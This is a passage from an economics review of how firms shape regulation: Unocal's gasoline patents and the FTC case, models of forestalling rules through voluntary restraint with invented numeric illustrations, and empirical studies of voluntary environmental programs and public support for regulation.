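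Denicolò points out that a signaling firm, unlike a forestalling one, may lobby openly for the stricter rule. Denicolò's examples include the oil company Arco, which supported California's strict new gasoline standards while the industry's trade association opposed them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base its standard on that fuel. Denicolò cites a study that found the industry became more concentrated after the rules took effect. This suggests Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense, but it does not show that Arco's early work persuaded the regulator.

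DuPont is the other example. It was a leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, and was losing business to smaller producers. It spent more than $400 million on substitutes and supported the limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. It later announced that it would start phasing out its own production a year early. Puller quotes the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who said the difficulties in the negotiations were all about "who was going to gain an edge over who." That is a well-informed outsider's opinion of the motive. The early phaseout also came after the treaty, so it could have influenced only later decisions to tighten the limits.

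### A leader that wants a weaker standard

A firm that moves first may want a weaker rule. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, studied two firms that sell products of different quality, where quality can include being better for the environment. The government will set a minimum standard. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level beforehand, the government sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and society is worse off.

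The leader wants a weaker standard because of how the firms compete. In Puller's model, customers do not care whether a product meets the standard, so the rule affects profits only through costs. In the model of Lutz and colleagues, some customers pay more for quality, and each firm earns more when its product differs clearly from the other's. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), explains that a minimum standard leads both firms to raise their quality but makes their products more alike, so they compete harder on price and the industry's profits fall.

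A stricter standard improves both products if the leader has not yet committed itself, but can improve only the competitor's once it has, so the government has less reason to be strict. The leader may then win public praise for exceeding a standard that is low because of its own early move. Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays between a law calling for new standards and the standards themselves are dangerous because they give the leader time to commit.

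A firm that exceeds a standard before the law requires it can thus bring about a stricter rule or a weaker one, depending largely on where its profit comes from. A firm that earns a premium because its competitors are worse has a reason to keep the legal minimum low. If customers will not pay extra, the firm has more to gain from a rule that imposes the same kind of cost on its competitors.

### Unocal's gasoline patents

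The California gasoline rules that Arco supported also produced the best-documented case of a firm helping to write a standard it would profit from. The firm was Union Oil Company of California (Unocal), and most of the details come from an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against it in 2003. *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*, a 2004 opinion by Muris, then the FTC's chairman, sets out the agency's allegations, which no trial had yet tested.

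In 1988 California's legislature ordered the state's Air Resources Board to cut pollution from cars by cost-effective means, including new standards for gasoline. Unocal was researching how gasoline's composition affects emissions, and in December 1990 it applied for a patent on the results. In June 1991 the board held a public workshop on its proposed standards, which at that point did not limit T50, the temperature at which half of a fuel has evaporated. Nine days later, Unocal presented its research to the board's staff to convince them that T50 was important. It did not mention the patent application, which covered fuels defined partly by their T50.

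On July 1 Unocal gave the board its equations for predicting emissions and asked it to keep them confidential because they might give the company a competitive advantage. In August Unocal wrote that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to anyone who asked. The board published the equations to support its proposal and in November 1991 adopted limits on eight properties of gasoline. Unocal's pending patent claims covered five of the eight, including T50. The following March, the company amended its claims to match the new rules more closely.

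The patent office granted the patent in February 1994, but Unocal did not announce it until January 1995. By then, according to the FTC, other refiners had spent billions of dollars rebuilding their plants to make the new gasoline. Six of them sued to have the patent declared invalid. One was Arco, which had supported the standard and now might have to pay a competitor for the right to meet it. A jury upheld the patent and awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon sold from March to July 1996. After losing an appeal, the refiners paid $91 million in damages, costs and legal fees. Unocal also licensed its patents to other companies and publicly predicted that it would earn up to $150 million a year from licenses.

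Puller treats the case as an example of a firm using innovation to raise its rivals' costs. The patent prevented the spillovers that would have undermined the strategy. The royalties made the strategy more profitable than usual, because Unocal received its competitors' extra spending directly. Unocal did not have to stay in the business to collect royalties, and in March 1997 it completed the sale of its West Coast refineries and gasoline stations.

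Unocal contributed research and advocacy, and the case does not depend on whether it sold cleaner gasoline before the law required it. The case therefore fits the information channel better than it fits self-restraint. It also differs from Denicolò's model, in which the government learns the true cost of compliance. The FTC alleged that Unocal made the standard look cheaper than it was by concealing the royalties.

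Whether Unocal changed the rule is less certain than the sequence of events suggests. In post-trial proposed findings, lawyers for the FTC (2005) argued that Unocal had developed its research and joined the rulemaking to gain a competitive advantage, and that the board had used Unocal's equations to develop its standards and included the company's slides as technical support. Unocal's *Respondent's Post-Trial Brief* (2005) argued in response that the company's statements were true, that it had no duty to disclose a patent application, and that the board would have limited T50 anyway. The FTC's economic expert, Carl Shapiro, had conceded under questioning that he could not rule out that the standards the board adopted would have been its best choice even without the alleged deception.

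### The antitrust protection of lobbying

Unocal's main legal defense was that antitrust law did not apply. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects attempts to influence government from antitrust liability. In Noerr, decided in 1961, truckers accused railroads of running a publicity campaign for laws that would damage the trucking business. The railroads had disguised their material as the views of independent citizens. The Court still ruled for the railroads, reasoning that a representative government needs to hear what people want and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. In Pennington, a 1965 case about the coal industry, the Court extended the protection to lobbying executive officials and made clear that it applies even when the aim is to harm competitors.

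A company therefore does not violate antitrust law just by campaigning openly for a rule because the rule will hurt its competitors. The best-established exception is "sham" petitioning, in which a firm does not care about winning and uses the legal process itself to burden a competitor, for example by filing baseless objections to delay the competitor's plans. That exception did not fit Unocal, which wanted the rule. The Supreme Court had also suggested that lies could lose protection in settings less political than a legislature, but it had not settled when they would.

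An administrative law judge dismissed the whole complaint in November 2003 (FTC 2003). He considered the board's rulemaking similar to legislation and held that the doctrine protected Unocal's efforts to influence it, even if the allegations of deception were true. He also ruled that the remaining claims, about Unocal's statements to industry groups, depended on questions of patent law that the FTC had no power to decide.

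Puller's account ends with this dismissal, but in July 2004 the five commissioners unanimously reversed the judge and reinstated the charges. The FTC explained that a false statement loses protection only in limited circumstances, such as when a firm makes it outside the political arena and the statement is deliberate, factually verifiable and central to the outcome. It must also be possible to prove and repair the harm without undermining the agency that the firm deceived. On the facts alleged, the commissioners thought the gasoline proceedings could meet this test, because the board had limited discretion and had to rely on companies for accurate information.

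The trial ran from October 2004 to January 2005. Before the judge ruled, Chevron agreed to buy Unocal for about $18 billion, and in June 2005 the FTC announced a settlement of both the antitrust case and its objections to the merger. The companies agreed to stop enforcing the gasoline patents, drop their pending lawsuits over them and give up the remaining patent rights. The FTC estimated that the royalties could have cost Californians more than $500 million a year. Unocal's own expert had estimated that refiners would pass about 90 percent of the royalties on to drivers.

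Consumers who had already paid higher prices brought a separate class action and settled it for $48 million, according to TZ Legal's *CARB Compliant Gasoline Cases II*. The FTC gave final approval to its own settlement in August 2005. Unocal admitted no violation, and no judge ruled on whether the company had deceived the board or whether the board would have written a different standard if it had known about the patents.

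## How restraint can forestall a rule

A firm that expects to lose from a rule would rather prevent it. In 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten controls on derivatives sales, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were trying to head off legal restrictions. The technical director of the appliance manufacturers' association once said that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government." Both examples appear in the 1998 working version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 2000), which presents the best-known model of forestalling.

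In this model, firms and citizens compete to shape the law, much as in Becker's theory of pressure groups. The firms are identical and no new ones can enter the market, so no firm could use a stricter law to profit by raising its rivals' costs. They only have to decide whether preventing the law is cheaper than fighting over it.

### The three stages

In the first stage, the firms choose how much pollution to prevent voluntarily, and the choice is binding. A firm might bind itself by building the restraint into its equipment, or by selling an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest.

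In the second stage, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. To enter, they must pay a fixed organizing cost, which covers learning how the pollution affects them, finding out which remedies would work and agreeing on a common position. If they enter, both sides lobby over how much more the law will require firms to cut pollution. Citizens' spending makes the law stricter and firms' spending makes it weaker, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

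In the third stage, the firms compete as in the Cournot examples. Their costs now depend on their total abatement, voluntary and mandatory. Citizens are also the firms' customers, so they care about the price as well as the pollution.

Restraint in the first stage changes how hard each side would lobby in the second. Each citizen spends on lobbying until another dollar brings only a dollar's worth of benefit. If firms have already removed much of the pollution, removing more is worth less to citizens, so they would spend less. The firms would spend more to resist further cuts, because they have already used their cheapest ways to reduce pollution. Maxwell and colleagues describe the citizens as "soft" and the firms as "tough." They suggest that forestalling is even more likely when firms have invested in equipment that cannot meet a stricter standard, because a law would force them to scrap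 it.

A company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less profitable, for instance by building enough capacity to start a price war. This does not change the competitor's payoff from staying out. Restraint, by contrast, makes citizens better off whether or not they push for a rule, but it deters them from pushing because they get its full benefit only if they don't. If they do, some of the restraint only replaces abatement that the law would have required anyway.

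### A simplified illustration

The following example leaves out prices and lobbying and treats the industry as a single firm. Its form comes from a later model in Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), but the figures are invented. A law requiring 10 units of abatement passes with probability 0.5 if citizens pay their organizing cost, f. Abating z units costs the industry z² and is worth z to citizens. The two sides' payoffs are on separate scales, so they cannot be added.

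If the industry voluntarily abates z units, citizens who stay out get z. Citizens who fight have an even chance of raising abatement from z to 10, so they stay out if:

0.5 × (10 − z) ≤ f

Suppose f is 2. If the industry does nothing, citizens get 0 by staying out and 5 − 2 = 3 by fighting, so they fight. The industry then expects to pay half of 100, or 50. Each unit of restraint adds 1 to the citizens' payoff from staying out but only 0.5 to their payoff from fighting. At 6 units both payoffs equal 6, and the citizens stay out. The industry pays 36 instead of an expected 50, which gives it a strategic return of 14.

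| Organizing cost (f) | Restraint needed | Cost of that restraint | Industry's choice | Citizens' payoff | Citizens' payoff from fighting an unrestrained industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | Fights | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | Restrains itself | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Restrains itself | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

When f is 1, the industry would have to abate 8 units, at a cost of 64, to keep citizens out, so it prefers to fight. When f is 5, citizens would stay out even if the industry did nothing. Forestalling pays only when f is between about 1.5 and 5, and within that range the industry abates less as f rises. Abating too little to keep citizens out is worse for the industry than not abating at all. If it abates 5 units when f is 2, citizens still fight, and the industry's expected cost rises from 50 to 62.5.

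Maxwell and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, except that forestalling can pay even if organizing costs nothing, because citizens also want to avoid the cost of lobbying.

In the model, a government that helps citizens take part in politics can leave them worse off. Some American states provide such help by funding offices that represent consumers when utilities ask to change their rates. In the illustration, a subsidy that lowers f from 5 to 4 gets citizens 2 units of abatement instead of none. But a subsidy that lowers f from 2 to 1 makes forestalling too expensive for the industry, and the citizens' payoff falls from 6 to 4. Maxwell and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that such help always benefits the people it is meant for.

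### When a likelier law brings less restraint

Economists and officials usually assume that a more credible threat of legislation leads to more self-regulation. Lyon and Maxwell showed that the relationship is less simple. Let p be the probability that the law passes if citizens fight. The restraint needed to keep them out is then:

10 − f ÷ p

When a law is more likely, this figure is higher, so forestalling the law costs more. But the expected cost of doing nothing is also higher. When f is 1, the industry's best choice changes three times as p rises.

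| Probability of the law (p) | Restraint needed | Cost of that restraint | Expected cost of a fight | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Does nothing |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Restrains itself |
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 64 | 50 | Fights |
| 0.90 | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Restrains itself |

When the law is unlikely, a small restraint is enough to keep citizens from campaigning for it. When the law is almost certain, the industry would have to abate nearly 10 units anyway, so it may as well abate slightly less voluntarily and spare citizens the cost of a campaign. When the likelihood is in between, forestalling the law is expensive and the industry has a fair chance of escaping it, so the industry risks a campaign instead. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an industry may therefore act early in the life of an issue, do nothing more for a while as the threat grows, and then act again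 when a law is close.

An industry rarely knows exactly what it would cost its opponents to organize. Suppose p is 0.5 and f could be 1.8, 2 or 2.2, each equally likely. Restraint of 6.4 units would keep citizens from organizing in every case and cost about 41. Restraint of 6 units would cost 36 if it worked, but it has a one in three chance of failing, which raises its expected cost to about 47. The industry therefore restrains itself more than it would if it knew that f was 2.

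If f could instead be 1, 2 or 3, the industry would need 8 units, at a cost of 64, to keep citizens out in every case. Its expected cost is lowest, at 44, with only 4 units, even though the citizens then fight two times out of three. In Lyon and Maxwell's own simulations, uncertainty can also increase or reduce restraint. So an industry that restrains itself to forestall a law may still face a campaign for one, even if it calculated correctly.

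### Free-riding among firms

When an industry has several firms, each would prefer the others to pay for the restraint. Suppose the industry in the illustration has two identical firms. Abating z units costs each firm z² ÷ 2, and citizens care about the firms' average abatement. With f at 2 and p at 0.5, both firms must abate 6 units to keep citizens out, at a cost of 18 each. If neither abates, each expects to lose 25.

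If one firm abates 6 units and the other does nothing, citizens still fight for a law, but they are likely to win a weaker one because less pollution is left to fight over. If that law would require 7.5 units, the holdout expects to pay about 14, which is less than the 18 it would pay for its share of the restraint. The holdout benefits from the weaker law without paying for the restraint that led to it, so the firms cannot sustain an equal division of the restraint.

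Now suppose f is 3. Each firm has to abate only 4 units, at a cost of 8. A smaller restraint also weakens the law less. If the law would require 8.5 units when only one firm has acted, a holdout's expected cost is about 18, so both firms do their share without any agreement.

Maxwell and colleagues reach this result more generally. When citizens' organizing costs are high enough, firms can forestall a law without coordinating, because each knows that citizens will fight for the law if it doesn't do its part. When those costs are somewhat lower, firms can forestall the law only if they coordinate.

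Adding firms makes free-riding worse, but it also changes how strict a law the citizens could win, and the model does not predict in which direction. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study by Arora and Cason that found voluntary abatement more likely in industries with many competing firms. Not every firm has to take part. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) modeled an industry that had to meet a joint target to avoid an emissions tax, and found that some firms still had an incentive to participate.

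### Whether firms should be allowed to coordinate

Maxwell and colleagues argue that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate on how much pollution they cut. Coordination lets firms forestall a law in more cases, and if citizens gain whenever this happens, prosecuting the firms for collusion would hurt both firms and citizens. To the best of their knowledge, American antitrust law does not prevent firms from setting these cuts together. The EPA held conferences that encouraged companies to cooperate on voluntary cuts in toxic emissions.

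One objection is that firms may use such an agreement to run a cartel. They can't do so in the model because they coordinate only on abatement and then compete on output. But in a real industry, the cheapest way to pollute less may be to produce less, so an agreement to cut pollution may also restrict output. The two firms in the Cournot example with unit costs of $10 had reason to agree on lower output even though they faced no prospect of a law.

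The danger depends on what the firms agree to do. If each installs a filter that adds $4 to its unit cost and then sells as much as it likes, both usually earn less, as the two-firm table showed, so such an agreement would be a poor way to collude. Maxwell and colleagues note that economists call self-regulation a cartel when it restricts quantities or sales territories. The case for allowing coordination is therefore much weaker when firms agree to delay or withhold products, as AI companies might also want to do.

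### Bargaining under a legislative threat

Firms can also negotiate with the government before they act. The European Commission, for example, reached agreements with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to reduce the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) studies such negotiations when a law may follow if they fail. Their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that benefits both.

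To see why, suppose in the illustration that the regulator values abatement as citizens do, and that a law requiring 10 units will pass with a probability of 0.5 if the talks fail. The regulator then expects 5 units without an agreement and will accept anything above that. The industry expects to pay 50, so it will accept anything up to about 7.1 units. Both sides prefer 6 units for certain to an even chance of 10. The regulator gets more than the 5 it expects, and the industry avoids the risk of paying for the last few units, which are by far the most expensive. Where they settle between 5 and 7.1 depends on who bargains better.

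If the probability of the law rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 9 and about 9.5 units. Segerson and Miceli find that a stronger threat generally increases abatement under an agreement, and that a strong enough threat can, but does not always, bring it to the level that is best for society. This relationship is simpler than the one Lyon and Maxwell found for self-regulation, because when both sides can negotiate, some agreement is always better for both than a fight. Under self-regulation, the industry must choose between keeping citizens out and risking a fight, and a stronger threat can lead it to risk the fight.

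Bargaining with several firms reintroduces free-riding, and Segerson and Miceli find that it can make an agreement less likely. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000) finds that the firm most opposed to controls largely determines the outcome. Most models avoid these complications by having one representative bargain for the whole industry, as Brau and Carraro note in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (2011).

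### Promises that no one can enforce

Few of these agreements are legally binding, so when a firm breaks one, the regulator can usually only go back to the legislature. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) examines when such agreements are worth having. A 2004 version, *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, sets out the reasoning.

In the model, a polluter can lobby to weaken the law that would punish it for breaking its promise. The law also takes time to arrive, and a later cost matters less to the polluter than an immediate one. Let d be the present value to the polluter of one dollar of cost at that later date. It keeps its promise only if:

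cost of keeping the promise ≤ d × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying against it)

Suppose the law would require 6 units of abatement, which cost 36, and the polluter would spend another 14 on lobbying to keep the law that mild. The punishment would cost the polluter 50 in total. If d is 0.8, the polluter will keep any promise that costs up to 40, or about 6.3 units, so an agreement can achieve more than the law would. If d is 0.6, the polluter will keep only promises that cost up to 30, or about 5.5 units, and the law would achieve more.

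The polluter will sign an agreement in either case, because signing delays the law even if the polluter plans to break its promise. When d is 0.6, the delay alone reduces the present cost of the law from 50 to 30. The regulator therefore can't infer from a signature whether the polluter will comply. In Glachant's model the regulator does not know d exactly, so it must either ask for so little that even an impatient polluter would comply, or ask for more and risk getting nothing until the law passes.

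Effective lobbying weakens the law, which makes an agreement more attractive by comparison, but a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the agreement. In the published article, Glachant concludes that non-binding agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future.

### Whether both sides gain

According to Maxwell and colleagues, forestalling leaves both firms and citizens better off than if the firms had done nothing and the citizens had fought. The firms must gain, or they would not have restrained themselves. Citizens would do better fighting firms that had already restrained themselves than fighting unrestrained ones, because total abatement would be higher and they would spend less on lobbying. The firms do just enough to make staying out as good for citizens as fighting restrained firms,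 so citizens who stay out are also better off than if they had fought unrestrained firms. When f is 2 in the illustration, citizens get 6 by staying out, compared with 3 from fighting unrestrained firms. In the full model, the result also requires that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

The claim is relative to a costly political fight, which is a low standard. Maxwell and colleagues show that such a fight produces less abatement than is best for society, partly because citizens outnumber firms and so have a worse free-rider problem. Forestalling can produce even less. When f is 4, citizens accept 2 units of abatement, although a fight would bring 5 on average. They still gain because they avoid the cost of organizing.

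People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign have no organizing cost to save, so they get 2 units instead of an expected 5. The model leaves these people out because every citizen in it who suffers from the pollution pays an equal share of the organizing cost. If much of the harm falls on people in other countries or on future generations, firms and campaigners can both gain from forestalling the law while those people lose.

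#### If the restraint is not binding

Maxwell and colleagues state that a restraint that does not bind has no strategic effect. If the industry can easily reverse its restraint, citizens who foresee the reversal will ignore the restraint and fight at once, so the industry will have no reason to offer it. Citizens who do not foresee the reversal are worse off than if the industry had done nothing. When f is 2, they stay out because they expect 6 units, but they get none, and fighting would have given them a payoff of 3.

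The threat of a law can sometimes keep an industry from abandoning a restraint it could reverse. If citizens can organize later at the same cost, the industry has to keep abating 6 units to deter them. But the restraint lasts only as long as the threat does. If the campaigners disband and f rises to 5, or legislators lose interest and p falls to 0.2, the industry can stop abating without prompting citizens to organize. A law passed while interest was high would normally stay in force.

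#### If citizens are not well informed

Citizens in the model see how much the firms have abated and know what it is worth to them. If they could not check, the industry could abate 1 unit, claim 6 and keep them from fighting for a rule. The citizens would then get 1, when fighting would have given them 3.5. Maxwell and colleagues report the concern that chemical companies could use their Responsible Care codes as a reason to refuse stricter practices, and cite an author who wrote that Union Carbide had already done so. If citizens know they cannot check, they may dismiss even genuine restraint, which would leave the industry no strategic reason to restrain itself.

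The model's treatment of information is also hard to reconcile with its organizing cost, which includes the effort of learning how pollution affects citizens and which remedies would work. Citizens must already know these things to judge whether firms have done enough for them to stay out. When a harm is technical and mostly invisible, they are likely to judge before they have this information. They may then stay out when they should fight, and firms that understand this can do less to keep them out.

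#### If voluntary and mandatory action cost different amounts

The model assumes that a unit of abatement costs the same whether a firm chooses it or the law requires it. Voluntary action may be cheaper because each firm can choose its own method. If it costs 25% less in the illustration, 8 units cost 48, and forestalling becomes worthwhile even when f is 1. Voluntary action may instead cost more, for instance when a law would let firms trade permits and so make the cuts where they are cheapest. If it costs 50% more, 6 units cost 54, and the industry fights even when f is 2.

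A difference in cost therefore mainly changes how often an industry forestalls a rule. When it does, the industry still gains, since it would not otherwise have restrained itself, and citizens still gain unless the higher cost raises the prices they pay. The claim that both sides gain depends less on the assumption about cost than on the other two assumptions.

#### If the regulator can negotiate afterwards

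The claim also depends on what the regulator can do after firms restrain themselves. In Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), a regulator has to gather evidence and persuade legislators, and a law is more likely to pass if the regulator puts in more effort. If the industry has already restrained itself, the regulator has less to gain from a law, so it puts in less effort and the law is less likely to pass.

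Suppose abatement still costs the industry z², but each unit is now worth 20 to the public, on the same scale as the industry's costs. The best level of abatement for society is then 10 units. Suppose also that achieving a probability p costs the regulator 100 × p², and that in any negotiation the regulator can get the most abatement the industry would accept. The industry then minimizes its expected cost by voluntarily abating about 3.5 units.

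| | No restraint | Restraint of 3.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the law without an agreement | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Industry's expected cost | 50 | 31 |
| Society's net benefit if only a law can follow | 25 | 62 |
| Abatement under an agreement | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Society's net benefit under an agreement | 91 | 80 |

If the regulator can only pursue a law, the industry's restraint benefits society, because the regulator could make the same effort as before and get a better result whenever the law failed. If the regulator can also negotiate, the restraint makes society worse off. It makes a law less likely, which strengthens the industry's bargaining position, so the industry agrees to 5.5 units instead of 7.1.

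Fleckinger and Glachant prove that this holds generally in their model. When the regulator is willing to negotiate, the industry restrains itself only if doing so gets it an easier agreement, and it has reason to do so only if the regulator is a strong bargainer. The results also hold when the industry can lobby. They do not hold when the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass. Self-regulation then makes no difference to society's net benefit.

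The public does worse in all these negotiations if the regulator favors the industry. Glachant describes an earlier model by Lars Gårn Hansen in which a politically biased regulator and a polluter both benefit from an agreement because it keeps the decision away from the legislature, which would have passed the law that was best for society. In *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements* (2005), a later review of actual agreements, Hansen raised the "worrying possibility" that many of them achieve less than the most likely regulation would have, and cost more for what they achieve. Hansen cautioned that the findings were not conclusive and that the agreements might not be representative.

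## Evidence that voluntary action weakens demand for regulation

Forestalling works only if firms restrain themselves when they face the threat of a rule, and if their restraint then makes other people less willing to fight for the rule. Economists have tested the first claim mainly with pollution records, which make it hard to separate the threat of a rule from other pressures on a company. Political scientists and legal scholars have tested the second on the public with survey experiments, which are better at isolating a cause but have produced conflicting results.

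### Toxic chemicals in the American states

Since 1987 American manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, though the law does not limit those releases. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxic Release Inventory, which first appeared in June 1989 and made it much easier for campaigners to learn what local factories were emitting. In the model of forestalling, an industry can be pushed into restraining itself when it becomes easier for campaigners to organize. Releases did fall, by 40 percent from 1987 to 1992 for the 17 chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues studied in their 1998 working paper.

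They tested whether releases were lower where new rules were more likely. For each state and year, they divided releases of the 17 chemicals by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of those releases. They measured the threat of regulation by membership per resident in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and are already organized, so they can more easily press for a state rule or strict enforcement of a federal one.

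Comparing membership and pollution directly could mislead, because pollution may itself affect membership. People who value a clean environment may move to cleaner states, for example. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education level, income, population and share of Republican voters, which explained nearly three-quarters of the variation. They then tested whether predicted membership was associated with lower releases.

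It was, and the association was highly significant. States with higher predicted membership also cut their releases per dollar of shipments by more over the period. By 1992 the states had become more alike, except for Montana, where releases per dollar had, if anything, risen. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organizing was still too expensive there for firms to worry about a rule, but this explanation was made after the fact and covers only one state.

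The estimate is reliable only if education and Republican voting, which help to predict membership but do not appear in the second stage, affect pollution solely through membership. That assumption is hard to defend, because a state with many graduates may have newer factories, or more customers and employees who dislike pollution. Because the second stage includes each state's land area, which never changes, it cannot also control for every other permanent difference between states, and much of the result may come from comparing states that had always differed.

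It is also unclear what membership measures. Conservation groups lobby for rules, but they also sue companies, organize boycotts and talk to newspapers, and a firm might cut its releases to avoid any of these. Firms also had investors to consider. Maxwell and colleagues cite Hamilton's finding that reporting companies lost $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Shareholders may have feared new rules, but they may equally have feared lawsuits and cleanup bills.

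### The 33/50 program

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The 33/50 program offered favorable publicity and a little technical help, and it did not penalize companies that refused to join or missed the targets. From 1991 to 1994 releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent, while releases of all other chemicals in the inventory fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues thought the program might have worked as an implied threat of federal regulation.

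At most, the program accounts for the difference between the two figures, because the other chemicals were declining without it. Its targets were also measured from 1988, so reductions that companies made before the program began counted toward its success.

Later research attributed even less of the decline to the program. Khanna and Damon, in a 1999 study of chemical companies, still found that participation had lowered releases significantly. Maxwell and colleagues had described the 17 chemicals as unregulated, but the Clean Air Act required companies to phase out two of them because they damage the ozone layer. Gamper-Rabindran excluded those two in a 2006 study and found no reduction attributable to the program in several major industries. In 2007, Vidovic and Khanna concluded that participants' releases had already been falling, and that this earlier trend accounted for much of the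 decline.

These criticisms make the gap between 42 and 22 percent poor evidence that firms respond to threats. The idea could still be right, because companies may have been cutting releases since the 1980s in response to threats. But firms also join voluntary programs when they face no serious threat. The US government started voluntary climate programs in the 1990s when there was no such threat, and the programs attracted members with modest benefits such as information about what other companies were doing.

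### Responsible Care

In a 2000 study, King and Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies did. They also found some evidence that members improved more slowly. They attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let members benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it required.

The program may still have weakened the demand for chemical regulation despite the slow improvement. Whether it did depends on what voters, campaigners and officials believed about it, which emissions data do not measure.

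### How voters, activists and officials respond

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested those beliefs directly. They ran experiments on voters, government officials and environmental activists, whom they reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Participants first said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about a voluntary step companies might take and answered again.

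The voluntary programs differed in how much companies would do and how many would take part. In the packaging example, either half or all of the companies would use either 30 or 70 percent recycled content in their containers. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek the strict rule, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

Malhotra (2019), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports simulations of the political contest. With no voluntary action, the side that wanted regulation won in 68 percent of cases. It won in 16 percent when the whole industry adopted a shallow program and in 4 percent when the whole industry adopted a deep one. Deep action without broad participation made only a slight difference. These percentages are shares of simulated contests, not of people who changed their minds, so they make the effect look larger than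 a shift in opinion would.

They still illustrate the industry's incentives. Suppose the percentages were the true chances of a law that would cost an industry $100 million. The shallow program would then be worth $52 million to the industry, and making it deep would be worth only $12 million more. If making it deep cost more than that, the industry would have no financial reason to do so.

This result differs from what the models of forestalling imply. In those models, citizens stay out of politics because firms have already removed much of the harm. If half the companies use 70 percent recycled content and the other half use none, the average is 35 percent (assuming companies of equal size), which is better than the 30 percent reached when every company meets the shallow standard. Yet full participation reassured people more. Malhotra suggests that a program covering the whole industry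 looks like a true substitute for a law, which would also bind everyone.

An industry that wants to forestall a rule therefore needs even its least willing members to take part, and they are more likely to agree to a low standard than a high one. The experiments compared participation by half an industry with participation by all of it, so they did not test how much a single holdout would weaken the effect.

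### When a single company acts

Many real commitments come from one company at a time. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested two such cases on more than 2,800 Americans. ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is investors' label for this kind of corporate conduct.

In their first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Some also learned that the company supported, or opposed, a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Coca-Cola had taken both positions in different places, so the researchers could describe either one truthfully. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but they had no significant effect on support for the bill and did not make Coca-Cola's position on it more persuasive.

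Kim and colleagues designed the second study to maximize the chance that voluntary action would change people's views. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals, together with praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale in a comparison between separate groups, and by about 5 points in a comparison of the same people before and after reading.

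The small increase in support for regulation seems to be the net result of two opposite reactions. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so were less supportive of regulation. But those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a rule, and this belief was associated with greater support. The same announcement can thus help forestall regulation while also making it look more achievable. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the evidence for the two reactions is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

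Because Walmart is only one company, the result does not contradict what Malhotra and colleagues found about whole industries. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the earlier experiment, with full participation by the industry. They found no effect across the whole sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant. This failed replication makes a large effect on ordinary voters harder to believe, but it covers one issue and does not overturn experiments on six issues and three groups of people. It also does not affect the findings on activists and officials, who are more likely to start a campaign or write a rule.

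Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, had also found that corporate action can increase support for a law. They asked about laws that would make companies' existing practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, compulsory. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond what the firms had done, which may partly explain why the results differ. A company that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that a cage-free law is workable, but a company that uses more recycled plastic has not shown that anyone can do without plastic packaging.

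### Whose support changes

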